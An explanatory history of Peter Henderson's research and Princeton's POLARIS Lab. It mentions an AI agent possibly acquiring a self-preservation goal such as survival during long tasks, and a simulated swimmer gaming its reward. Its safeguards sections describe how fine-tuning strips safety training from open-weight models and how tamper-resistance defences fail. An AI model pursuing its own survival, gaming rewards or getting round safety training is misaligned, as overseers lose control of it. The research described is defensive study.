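# The Princeton POLARIS Lab: its founding, its mission and Peter Henderson's path from Stanford

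## Henderson's training in machine learning and law, up to 2021

The POLARIS Lab, Peter Henderson's research group at Princeton University, works on artificial intelligence (AI) law, AI safety and the use of AI in public legal services. Henderson is an assistant professor with a law degree and a doctorate in computer science. His Princeton profile, *Peter Henderson*, gives his research focus as "aligning machine learning, law, and policy". On his social media profile, Henderson (2025) lists his subjects as reinforcement learning, strategic decision-making, and AI and law.

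Henderson trained at Stanford University, where two research centres matter to this history. The Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) builds and tests data tools with government agencies. The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) studies the large models behind products such as chatbots. It launched in 2021 with roughly 160 students, faculty and researchers, according to VentureBeat's *Foundation models risk exacerbating ML's ethical challenges*. At Princeton, Henderson holds a joint post in the computer science department and the university's public policy school, the School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA). He also belongs to the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), where computer scientists and policy scholars work together.

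A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They often adapt it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of data. Reinforcement learning trains a system to favour certain actions by rewarding their results. Safety alignment is training meant to make a model follow its developer's rules and refuse harmful requests.

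### Amazon, McGill and the problem of unreliable results

Henderson started out as an engineer at Amazon, where he worked on the Alexa voice assistant and Amazon Web Services (AWS) before his master's degree, according to Karen Rouse in Princeton's 2023 announcement of his appointment. He then earned a master of science at McGill University and the Montréal Institute for Learning Algorithms (Mila), where David Meger and Joelle Pineau advised him. His published biographies don't date his time at Amazon, but a September 2017 paper places him at McGill. He is co-first author of that paper with Riashat Islam, and Meger and Pineau are co-authors.

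That paper was about how researchers compare reinforcement learning algorithms. These algorithms look for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ)], where r(sₜ) is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over chance events. Researchers usually supported a new algorithm with a plot or table of average returns (a return is the total reward the system collects). If the new algorithm's average was higher than the older algorithms' averages, its inventors could claim an advance.

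Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested how reliable such comparisons were. They ran four widely used algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR) on simulated bodies that have to learn to move. Most of the tests used HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, a single leg that hops. They varied one factor at a time and normally ran each configuration five times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the neural network's starting weights.

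Random seeds alone could produce what looked like a real difference in performance. The team ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the two learning curves was statistically significant by a standard test (p = 0.0016). One split of ten runs does not establish how often this happens, but the result was still troubling because, as the paper documents, some researchers averaged fewer than five runs or reported only their best ones.

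An algorithm's settings changed results even more. PPO reached an average return of 2,201 on HalfCheetah and 2,790 on Hopper with a policy network of two 64-unit layers, but only −1,180 and 61 with a larger network of 400 and 300 units. Henderson and colleagues note that the larger network may need other adjustments, such as a different learning rate. A researcher who changes only one setting can therefore unintentionally make a rival algorithm perform far worse.

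Code bases were perhaps the least visible source of variation, because two programs named for the same algorithm can differ in details that no paper mentions. On HalfCheetah, with the same settings, the original TRPO code averaged 1,939, the version in the rllab library averaged 834, and the version in OpenAI's Baselines library averaged 205. The last average had a standard error of 256, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

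The choice of test also mattered. DDPG had the highest average of the four algorithms on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Hopper, so a paper that reported only HalfCheetah would make DDPG look like the best of the four. On a third task, Swimmer, an agent could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without learning to swim.

Henderson and colleagues advised researchers to report every setting, the implementation details, the experimental setup and the evaluation method, both for a new algorithm and for the older ones they compare it with. They also advised researchers to publish their code, check that their versions of older algorithms perform as well as the inventors reported, average results over many random seeds, and test whether differences are statistically significant.

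They recommended tools including the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing runs to estimate how much the average could plausibly vary. On a walking task, ACKTR beat DDPG by 44% on average, but the bootstrap gave a plausible range of −81% to +112%. The paper set no minimum number of runs. It suggested a power analysis, in which researchers artificially raise one set of results, for example by a quarter, and count how often the test detects the change. If it seldom does, the experiment needs more runs. The evidence all came from one family of algorithms on simulated movement tasks, and five runs per configuration is itself a small sample.

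### Counting the energy

Henderson's interest in missing information later extended to energy use. In *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning*, Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020) drew a random sample of 100 papers from the 2019 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Only one included any measurement of energy use and none gave a carbon figure, although 45 reported running time and 46 named the hardware.

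Henderson and colleagues suspected that the difficulty of collecting the numbers was part of the reason, so they released a software tool, experiment-impact-tracker, that collects them. The tool reads the power draw of a computer's processors, graphics chips and memory while an experiment runs. It scales the total up to allow for cooling and other overheads, then multiplies the energy by the carbon intensity of the local grid, which is the grams of carbon dioxide (or the equivalent in other gases) released per kilowatt-hour. The paper's experiments used 24.3 kilowatt-hours and released about 8 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent.

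Emissions depended heavily on location. Coal power has a median carbon intensity of 820 grams per kilowatt-hour and hydroelectric power averages 24, and in a machine translation case study the choice of region changed emissions by a factor of up to 30. In tests on image classifiers, the number of arithmetic operations, which researchers commonly used as a measure of efficiency, often had no correlation with the energy consumed. The accounting leaves out emissions from manufacturing the hardware, which are difficult to assign to a single experiment.

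Researchers still cite both papers. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the 2017 paper in its references. *Ichnos+* (2026), which estimates the carbon footprint of scientific computing, cites the 2020 paper alongside other tracking tools such as Carbontracker and eco2AI. Researchers who cite the papers know their advice but may not follow it. There is at least some data on energy reporting. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, 2023) examined a large public repository of models and found that the share with reported carbon emissions had stalled. That evidence is three years old and covers a single site. Most likely, measuring emissions has become easy but reporting them is still optional, and many developers choose not to.

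### Two degrees at Stanford

Henderson was at Stanford by April 2020, when he submitted the energy paper to a journal. His coauthors included Pineau, from his time at McGill, and Dan Jurafsky, his doctoral adviser. He had entered a JD/PhD program, which combines a US law degree (JD) with a research doctorate. According to his Princeton profile, he completed both degrees in 2023.

Jurafsky, who studies language with computational methods, supervised Henderson's doctorate, and the legal scholar Daniel Ho advised him on his law degree, according to the biography that Princeton CITP published for a talk in April 2023. The biography also lists two fellowships. One came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation already acknowledged for its support in the 2017 paper. The other was a graduate student fellowship at RegLab, through which Henderson worked with government agencies, including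 on a later project about tax audits.

An early result of the RegLab connection was a 2021 paper, *When Does Pretraining Help?*, on whether extra training on legal text improves a language model's performance on legal tasks. The extra training helped, and the gains were largest when the text closely matched the task and there were few labelled examples to learn from. Such examples are often scarce in law because the people qualified to label legal documents are expensive. According to the curriculum vitae of Neel Guha, another RegLab fellow, Lucia Zheng and Guha were joint first authors, followed by Brandon Anderson, Henderson and Ho, and the paper won a best paper award at the International Conference on AI and Law.

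Henderson's connection to CRFM was looser, through one member of his thesis committee and two large collaborative publications. The Stanford catalogue record of his doctoral thesis, *Aligning law, policy, and machine learning for responsible real-world deployments* (2023), lists Jurafsky as supervisor and Ho and Percy Liang as further advisers and committee members. Liang was the corresponding author of CRFM's founding report and a lead author of its main evaluation project.

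*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) appeared on 16 August 2021. It has 114 authors, so it is hard to tell from the full list what each person did. However, each section has its own author list, and Henderson is listed first on two. He wrote the law section with six others, including Ho, Guha and Zheng, and the environment section with Lauren Gillespie and Jurafsky.

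The law section begins with the roughly 86% of low-income Americans with civil legal problems who report inadequate legal help or none, and it argues that foundation models could lower the cost of such help. It then uses an exchange with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to show why the models of the day were not ready. GPT-3 correctly stated that courts enforce a damages clause in a contract unless the sum is exorbitant. But given a contract that set damages of one million dollars for the late delivery of a Toyota Corolla, it answered that the buyer could collect the full million. It gave the same answer even when the prompt spelled out the rule and called the sum exorbitant. A single exchange with a model long since overtaken can't measure current ability, but it illustrates a problem that matters in legal work, because reciting a rule and applying it to facts are separate skills.

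In the environment section, which builds directly on the 2020 paper, Bommasani and colleagues propose that developers weigh a model M before deploying it, using the formula V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M). The overall value (V) is the social and environmental benefit (S) minus the social cost of the carbon released (C), the cost of the energy (E) and the cost of other environmental effects (O), such as pollution from chip factories. They acknowledge that estimates for many of these terms can differ by orders of magnitude, and they present the formula as a way to see which costs exist and how they compare. They also recommend that developers report energy and carbon costs.

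Henderson's role in CRFM's evaluation project is less clear. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tests and applied it to 30 language models. Earlier evaluations had covered, on average, only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios for each model; HELM raised that to 96%. Henderson is one of the paper's 50 authors, but is not among the three listed as leads or the six listed as major contributors. The project does share a concern with his work at McGill: Liang and colleagues found that changing a prompt's wording and format could move the same model's accuracy on the same task from 30% to 80%.

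### Legal work, and the reasons for a law degree

As a student, Henderson also did legal work outside research. He worked with Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at the California Supreme Court, though his Princeton CITP biography doesn't give his title or say when he held the post. At Stanford Law School he helped lead the Domestic Violence Pro Bono Project, which gives victims free legal help. In the Three Strikes Project he represented clients serving long prison sentences for minor crimes. He also contributed to the Stanford Native Law Pro Bono Project, which aims to improve Native Americans' experience of the law and the police.

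A longtime interest in civil rights and human rights led Henderson to study law, Rouse reports from a 2023 interview, which took place after he had finished the degree. He told her that he was "really focused on core machine learning" at the start of his doctorate, and that his research often extends into law and policy because of his interest in rights. His Stanford profile, written earlier, while he was still a student, lists three goals: to use AI to make governments fairer and more efficient, to keep AI from harmful uses, and to develop new machine learning methods for applications that benefit society.

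## The Stanford research that set the agenda, 2022 to 2023

Henderson's doctoral thesis, *Aligning law, policy, and machine learning for responsible real-world deployments*, has two halves. The first is about using machine learning for public benefit, and its main case study is a collaboration with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The second is about safeguards, specifically how developers should filter the text they train models on and how they could make a released model hard to adapt to harmful uses. Henderson also led a 2023 paper on copyright, which the thesis abstract does not mention. The paper belongs with the safeguards because it examines how developers can reduce the legal risks of their training data.

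### Choosing which tax returns to audit

The IRS runs two separate audit programs. Operational audits target returns that probably understate the tax due, so that the agency can collect the difference. Research audits check a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate the tax gap, the total that taxpayers owe but do not pay. In 2019, the IRS estimated the gap at $441 billion. Research audits are expensive, and many are of people who reported everything correctly.

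In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) asked whether a single set of audits could serve both purposes. Three of the eight authors listed the IRS as their affiliation, and the agency let the team use audit records with taxpayers' identities hidden.

The team called the problem an "optimize-and-estimate structured bandit". In a bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options, known as arms, and learns an arm's payoff only after choosing it. Here each arm is a tax return, and the payoff is the extra tax that an audit finds. "Structured" means that the payoff depends on known features of the return, so auditing one return helps to predict the result for similar ones. "Optimize-and-estimate" means that each year the agency must pick a batch of returns to audit that should bring in as much money as possible, and also estimate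 the average payoff across all returns, including those it never audits.

These goals conflict. Suppose a town has 100 taxpayers. Ten are high-risk and each owe $1,000 in unpaid tax, while the other 90 each owe $100. The true total is $19,000, or $190 per person. The tax office can conduct only ten audits. If it audits the ten high-risk taxpayers, it recovers $10,000, an average of $1,000 per audit. Applying that average to the whole town gives an estimate of $100,000, more than five times the true total.

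Now suppose the office picks five of the ten high-risk taxpayers at random and five of the other 90. A high-risk taxpayer has a 1 in 2 chance of an audit, so each one audited stands for two people. A low-risk taxpayer has a 1 in 18 chance, so each one audited stands for 18. The estimated total is (5 × $1,000 × 2) + (5 × $100 × 18) = $19,000, which is correct. In general, the estimated average is (1/N) Σ rᵢ/pᵢ, where N is the number of taxpayers, rᵢ is the amount found in audit i and pᵢ is that taxpayer's chance of an audit. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

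With the correction, the office recovers only $5,500 instead of $10,000. The estimate can also vary widely in a real town, where people within a group owe different amounts. If one of the five low-risk taxpayers owed $2,000, that audit alone would add $36,000 to the estimated total. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many samples, but any single estimate may be far off.

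The team's method, Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS), applies this correction to real returns. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, first predicts how much extra tax each audit would find. ABS then sorts the returns into bins by predicted risk and gives the riskier bins a higher chance of selection. It draws a bin, picks a return at random within it, and repeats until the audit budget runs out. One setting controls how strongly ABS favours risky returns, and another guarantees every bin a minimum chance of selection, which makes the estimate less variable.

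The team tested ABS on research audits from 2006 to 2014, using 500 pieces of information about each return. It treated the audited returns as the whole population, so it could check each method's estimate against the true average. Each method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year for audit, and the results arrived a year later, because most real audits take about that long. The team repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data.

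It compared ABS with several alternatives, including a greedy method that audits only the returns with the highest predicted payoffs and an ε-greedy method that adds some random audits. Both estimate the average by predicting a payoff for every return, so errors about the kinds of people they rarely audit can go uncorrected.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits finding under $200 |
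|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| ε-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| ABS, highest-revenue setting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| ABS, steadier setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

ABS found more than three times as much tax as random audits, and its revenue was statistically hard to distinguish from the greedy method's. It almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates were much less stable. An agency that mainly wanted an accurate estimate in any given year might reasonably prefer ε-greedy, which has a modest bias and a small spread. Henderson and colleagues put unbiasedness first because federal guidance from 2018 called for "statistically valid" estimates and the IRS still treated unbiasedness as a priority, although guidance from 2021 gave agencies more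 discretion.

The methods that found more tax also tended to select people with higher incomes for audit. One alternative, which favoured returns with uncertain payoffs, selected high earners even more often but didn't find more tax. The random forest's predictions were less accurate for high incomes, and the method treated that inaccuracy as a sign that a return was worth auditing.

All of this comes from replaying old audits, so the experiments cannot show how taxpayers would respond to a new audit policy. The research audits may also miss some of what the richest taxpayers hide. Henderson and his team spent time alongside IRS staff, and Rouse reported in 2023 that the agency was incorporating their findings into its operations. Henderson told her about a benefits scandal in the Netherlands, where a tax authority that relied on AI wrongly identified thousands of people as fraudsters. He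 said the staff who should have checked the algorithm's decisions were "rubber stamping" them.

According to Stanford University's list of his publications, RegLab's director Daniel Ho wrote other audit papers, on racial disparities and on fairness between income groups, without Henderson. The list does credit Henderson on two related papers: a review of sequential decision-making in law and public policy, and another study of how to estimate population averages.

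### What court records teach about filtering data

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, some of it private or offensive, and in 2022 they had no common standard for removing such material. In *Pile of Law* (2022), Henderson, Krass and colleagues reviewed five major training datasets and models, including GPT-3, and found that none had a filter for sensitive personal information. They suggested that developers learn from the rules of courts, which have long had to decide what to leave out of public records.

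The team released a dataset, also called Pile of Law, of about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources, such as court opinions, contracts, statutes and government publications. The text can help train models for legal work. It also records many decisions about privacy, because each source reflects the rules of the institution that published it.

The team compared US, German, Chinese and Canadian practice and found that virtually every system protects the identity of minors, and none normally allows the publication of birth dates, financial account numbers or identity numbers. The countries differ on other points. US, Canadian and Chinese courts usually name the parties in civil cases, while German courts remove all identifying details. US federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record, whereas Canada can seal one after a period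 of good behaviour and Germany automatically seals nearly all of them after a set time.

Courts also consider context. A US judge may let someone who alleges sexual assault sue under a pseudonym such as "Jane Doe", or may seal a record so the public cannot read it. Many of these protections apply even when the information is already public elsewhere. This matters for AI training because developers often assume they can use anything on a public web page.

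Henderson and colleagues recommended that developers routinely remove minors' names, birth dates and account and identity numbers. They suggested US court rules as a minimum, since the US system favours openness the most. For harder cases, they proposed that developers train models to imitate past court judgements, or let people ask to have their information removed.

To test the idea, they trained a small language model on decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which publishes some applicants' names and hides others. The model predicted from a single paragraph whether the board had used a pseudonym, with an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases) of about 80%. The team then added a sentence to unrelated biographies. The model became more likely to recommend a pseudonym when the sentence mentioned asylum or torture, and less likely when it mentioned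 a criminal offence. This broadly matches federal rules, which protect information about asylum and torture claims but allow disclosure in criminal proceedings.

Offensive language proved harder. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court quoted a law against interracial marriage while striking it down. Four automatic toxicity filters gave that quotation scores between 0.52 and 0.94, where 1 means certainly toxic. A sentence from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), which denied citizenship to the descendants of enslaved people, scored only 0.26 to 0.54. A developer who relied on such filters could delete a landmark civil rights decision while keeping a deeply racist one.

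The paper does not claim that the law always strikes the right balance, and its analysis concentrates on the United States. An initial model trained on the dataset performed only about as well as smaller models trained on narrower legal text.

### Making a model hard to misuse

Filtering takes place before training. The other safeguard in the thesis, task blocking, concerns what happens after a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, so a government could, for example, adapt a language model to identify dissidents.

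*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) found gaps in the existing protections. Export controls on chips do little once the weights are public, because fine-tuning needs much less computing power than the original training. Licences depend on enforcement, and restricted access fails if the weights leak, as those of Meta's Llama model did. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo that training by fine-tuning the model.

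Task blocking aims to make the model itself a poor starting point for a chosen harmful task. The team measured this by comparing the best score an attacker could reach by fine-tuning the released model with the best score from training on the same number of examples from random weights. If the released model scores no higher, it gives the attacker no advantage. The team called such a model "self-destructing", although nothing in it is deleted and it should still work normally on the tasks its developer wants to support.

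The training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates the attack. In each round, the program fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for several steps, as an attacker would, and measures how well the resulting versions perform. It then returns to the original weights and adjusts them so that the same fine-tuning would work less well. This alone could ruin the whole model, so the program also trains it on a desired task. In effect, it minimises L(desired) − L(harmful), where L(desired) is the model's error on the desired task and L(harmful) is its average error on the harmful task after the simulated attacks.

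The desired task in the test was to identify a person's profession from a short professional biography, and the "harmful" task was to identify their gender, a stand-in for more dangerous kinds of profiling. The team replaced gendered pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn the harmful task from ten examples. It applied MLAC to BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and then gave a simulated attacker 50 attempts to find the best fine-tuning settings.

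The blocking worked in this setting. No matter how many examples the attacker had, the blocked model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a model with random weights, but it could still identify professions. An older method, which removes information about the harmful task but doesn't rehearse the fine-tuning, had no apparent effect. Rehearsing 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

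Henderson and colleagues described this small experiment as a first step. They tested one pair of tasks on one tiny model and did not try every way of adapting it. They had trained the model directly on professions, so the test provides little evidence of whether it would remain easy to adapt to other useful tasks. A developer must also know the harmful task in advance and collect data on it, which can be risky. An attacker with plentiful data might succeed even when starting from random weights, in which case blocking could only increase the computing required.

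Later researchers pursued the same goal with much larger models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method as the first to withstand the paper's own extensive set of attacks. Henderson's group at Princeton and researchers at Google then re-examined that method and one other, but not the 2022 method.

The protections generally held up much less well than their inventors had reported. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested each defence only against the kinds of attack it was meant to resist. Even so, small changes, such as a new random seed or slightly different fine-tuning settings, could make a defence far less effective. Henderson had found in 2017 that seeds and settings could distort comparisons in reinforcement learning. The consequences are more serious here because an attacker can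 keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

Qi and colleagues acknowledged that such defences may make attacks harder and that better versions may follow. They advised developers to state exactly which attacks a safeguard can resist, much as testers certify that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer who publishes a model's weights should therefore not rely on these safeguards alone to prevent serious misuse.

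*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes another approach, which is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the biggest advance so far but still describes the barriers to removing safeguards as "frighteningly low".

### Copyright and fair use

Developers also train models on copyrighted books, articles, images and code, often without permission. In the United States their main defence is fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses of protected work without a licence. Judges weigh four factors that the Copyright Act lists:

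- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds a new purpose or character
- the nature of the original work, since creative works receive stronger protection than factual ones
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the market for the original.

Henderson, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* that developers could not take the fair use defence for granted. A model that learns general patterns of language from a novel has a different purpose from the novel. If the same model reproduces whole chapters on request, it serves much the same purpose as the book and may replace sales. Fair use might then protect the training but not the output. In experiments with text and computer code, the team confirmed that popular models could produce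 material considerably similar to protected works, but did not show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

The paper discusses several technical ways to reduce the risk. Developers can filter protected works out of the training data or copied passages out of the model's answers. They can try to trace an answer back to the training examples that shaped it, which could help to credit or pay creators. They can also use differentially private training, which limits how much any single example affects the model. None of these settles the legal question. A filter that blocks exact copies, for instance, would miss a story that reuses another author's characters and plot in different words, and such a story may still infringe copyright. Henderson told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that researchers could also look for ways to make models "more transformative".

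Henderson, Li and colleagues wanted the law to change along with the technology. They suggested, among other things, a safe harbour that would shield developers from some liability if they used strong technical protections. *Foundation Models and Copyright Questions*, their policy brief based on the research, repeated the case for combining legal and technical measures and warned that fair use "is not a panacea".

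Williams (2026) writes in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts have since decided several cases but have not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work. Two federal trial judges in California ruled in June 2025, and both limited their rulings to the facts of their cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that a court approved a $1.5 billion settlement of that case in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors who sued offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

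The Third Circuit issued the first appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The startup Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' Westlaw adds to court opinions. The court held that copyright protected 2,243 of these headnotes and that Ross's use of them to train a system meant to compete with Westlaw was not fair use, according to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026).

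Lawyers disagree about how broadly that ruling applies. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that Ross was not a generative AI case. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning nevertheless threatens generative AI companies.

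The rulings support the 2023 paper's warning that fair use is uncertain, but they also show the limits of filtering a model's output. Ross's tool gave lawyers passages from court opinions, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), so a filter for copied headnotes would have caught little. An output filter also would not have excused Anthropic's pirated library. Developers also have to consider how they obtain their training data and whether their product will compete with the source of that data.

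## Joining Princeton and building the lab, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, while still a doctoral student at Stanford, Henderson gave a talk at Princeton's CITP with almost the same title as his thesis. One of his examples was the collaboration with the IRS, where he was by then a part-time researcher, according to the biography CITP published with the abstract. He was also a technical adviser to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. He raised questions for both of his fields, asking whether particular algorithms comply with the law, whether a different design would suit its requirements better, and whether lawmakers know enough about how algorithms work to write rules that have any effect.

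Later that year, CITP announced that Henderson would join Princeton as an assistant professor in January 2024. Rouse wrote that Henderson would have joint appointments in computer science and SPIA. His office would be in Sherrerd Hall, alongside CITP's director, Arvind Narayanan, and faculty members Aleksandra Korolova, Jonathan Mayer and Prateek Mittal. Henderson was certainly teaching at Princeton by September 2024. He still works in Sherrerd Hall and now sits on CITP's steering committee, according to Princeton University.

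Henderson's appointment added to CITP's legal expertise. The centre already had Mayer, a Stanford law graduate who had been chief technologist of the Federal Communications Commission's enforcement bureau, and Mihir Kshirsagar, a former attorney in the New York Attorney General's internet and technology bureau, who led its technology policy clinic. Narayanan welcomed Henderson as an expert on copyright and generative AI, which Narayanan considered one of the most urgent questions in technology policy. A New York Times opinion piece had cited Henderson's fair use paper the month before the announcement.

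Henderson told Rouse that CITP was "pretty special" because it was close to the computer science department and brought in people from SPIA and elsewhere. He wanted to keep working with government agencies and nonprofits, partly because practical problems expose gaps in machine learning research. Stammbach and Henderson recount that on 11 April 2024, New Jersey's governor announced his support for a partnership between Princeton and the state's public defender, the office that represents people who can't afford a lawyer.

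### The lab's name and founding date

POLARIS stands for "Princeton Language+Law, Artificial Intelligence, & Society". CITP (2025) gave the full name on 16 April 2025 in the introduction to an interview with one of the lab's researchers.

The group has also used the name Princeton AI, Law, & Society Lab on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Its page there links to CITP and shows five team members. It offers a prototype index of New Jersey case law and two language models that, judging by their names, the group fine-tuned on oral arguments. The page is undated, but the activity on it suggests spring 2025. CITP was already using the name POLARIS around then.

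The date of the change is therefore unclear. The web address of Henderson's fall 2024 course contains the POLARIS name, so the name is at least that old unless the lab moved the page there later. By September 2025 the group had a website under the new name, and *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* (Nadeem, He and colleagues, 2025) referred readers to it. The Hugging Face profile of Boyi Wei, a doctoral student, now lists "Polaris Lab (Princeton)" among his organisations.

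The founding date is also uncertain. Henderson's appointment began in January 2024, so the group probably formed that year, and its current name was public by April 2025.

### How the mission has changed

In 2023, Henderson described his aim in two parts. The first was to develop general AI systems, "guided by law, policy and ethics", that could safely take on longstanding problems in government and society. The second was to use technical knowledge to make sure that laws and policies keep such systems safe and beneficial. The tax audit project is an example of the first, because federal guidance on statistically valid estimates shaped the algorithm's design. The fair use paper belongs to the second, because its proposals for changing the law depended on knowing what a filter or training method can prevent.

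His current Princeton biography keeps the 2023 phrase about aligning machine learning, law and policy for responsible deployments. It lists his subjects as AI safety, better reasoning by foundation models, research that combines the methods of law and computer science, and legal doctrine and policy, especially AI governance. The work on reasoning is new to the list and concerns what AI can do as well as how to control it. The biography no longer mentions using AI in government, but Henderson's work with New Jersey's public defenders shows that he did not abandon it.

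A third description comes from MATS, a program that pairs trainees in AI safety research with experienced mentors. Henderson runs a MATS research group, or stream, in New York City, and its page describes possible projects in more detail than either biography.

One direction is to write better rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. Henderson connects this with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI when people can't check all of its work. He suggests that lawyers' methods for interpreting and drafting rules could help, along with game theory, the mathematical study of how different parties' choices affect each other.

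He also proposes research on exploration over long tasks. In reinforcement learning, an agent explores by trying actions to see what happens. This can cause trouble if the reward doesn't quite match what the developer wants. In the 2017 paper, for example, a simulated swimmer earned a high return by flailing. Henderson expects this risk to grow as developers build agents to make discoveries. He asks whether warning signs differ between AI research, biology and cybersecurity, and how to distinguish an agent that is only trying to finish a long task from one that has acquired a goal of its own, such as survival.

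The remaining direction concerns the "jagged frontier", researchers' term for the way a model can perform very well on difficult tasks and then fail at something unexpected. Henderson wants to measure this unevenness as a property of a model. This could help researchers understand safety failures and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent.

Henderson has used law as a guide to the design of AI from the 2023 talk through to the MATS projects. The main additions are the measurement of uneven ability and work on agents that act over long periods, which brings him back to reinforcement learning, where he started. The MATS projects have little to do with the other half of the 2023 aim, using technical knowledge to improve the law. But Henderson wrote the MATS description for engineers. Applicants must have experience implementing and training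 models and must have led at least one research project, while a background in law is only "nice to have". The description is therefore better evidence of where his safety research is going than of the whole lab's priorities.

### Students and postdocs

The joint post lets Henderson supervise people from several disciplines. Xiangyu Qi, first author of the 2025 study of safeguards for open-weight models, was a doctoral student in electrical and computer engineering advised by Mittal and Henderson. He came from computer security, and his earlier papers dealt with backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a neural network and can later trigger. Qi has since completed his doctorate and become a researcher at OpenAI, according to MATS.

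Luxi (Lucy) He, who studied computer science and mathematics at Harvard, was a third-year computer science doctoral student in spring 2026. Her advisers are Henderson and Danqi Chen, and she works on the alignment and safety of language models and on how training data affects them. She had been a student researcher at Google and planned to spend the summer of 2026 as a research fellow at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Boyi Wei, the student with the POLARIS affiliation on Hugging Face, is in electrical and computer engineering and studies the safety alignment of language models and related legal questions. CITP's page *Boyi Wei* names Henderson as his adviser.

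Dominik Stammbach, a postdoctoral researcher with a doctorate from ETH Zürich, works on legal uses of language technology. In the April 2025 interview, he told CITP that such technology will always make some mistakes, and that users can't easily spot them because right and wrong answers look alike. He therefore looks for uses where mistakes do little damage, such as helping public defenders find relevant precedents. If a search misses something, he argued, the lawyer can search again.

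That is a sensible way to choose projects, but it works only if the lawyer realises that something is missing, and a lawyer who has never heard of a precedent may not search for it again. Stammbach expects his influence to be mostly indirect. He wants to find out what public agencies need and release data that other researchers can use to build it.

Inyoung Cheong joined CITP as a postdoctoral researcher advised by Henderson in October 2024, according to her CV. She trained in law in Seoul and at the University of Washington, and studies free speech and liability online. She is also building a system to evaluate whether AI agents comply with legal duties, which is similar to the work on rules that Henderson proposes to MATS trainees.

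Nimra Nadeem and Lucy He are joint first authors of a paper on how AI models interpret written rules. Their co-authors include Michel Liao, Chen and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former California Supreme Court justice for whom Henderson had worked as a student. Nadeem also uploaded the models on the lab's Hugging Face page. Nadeem's and Liao's formal positions in the group are unclear.

### The AI law course

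In fall 2024, Henderson taught "Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy", a course that SPIA and the computer science department offered jointly. The syllabus, Princeton University's *SPI 352/COS 352* (2024), assumes no technical knowledge. A final paper or project counted for 55% of the grade, written responses to the readings for 25% and participation for 20%.

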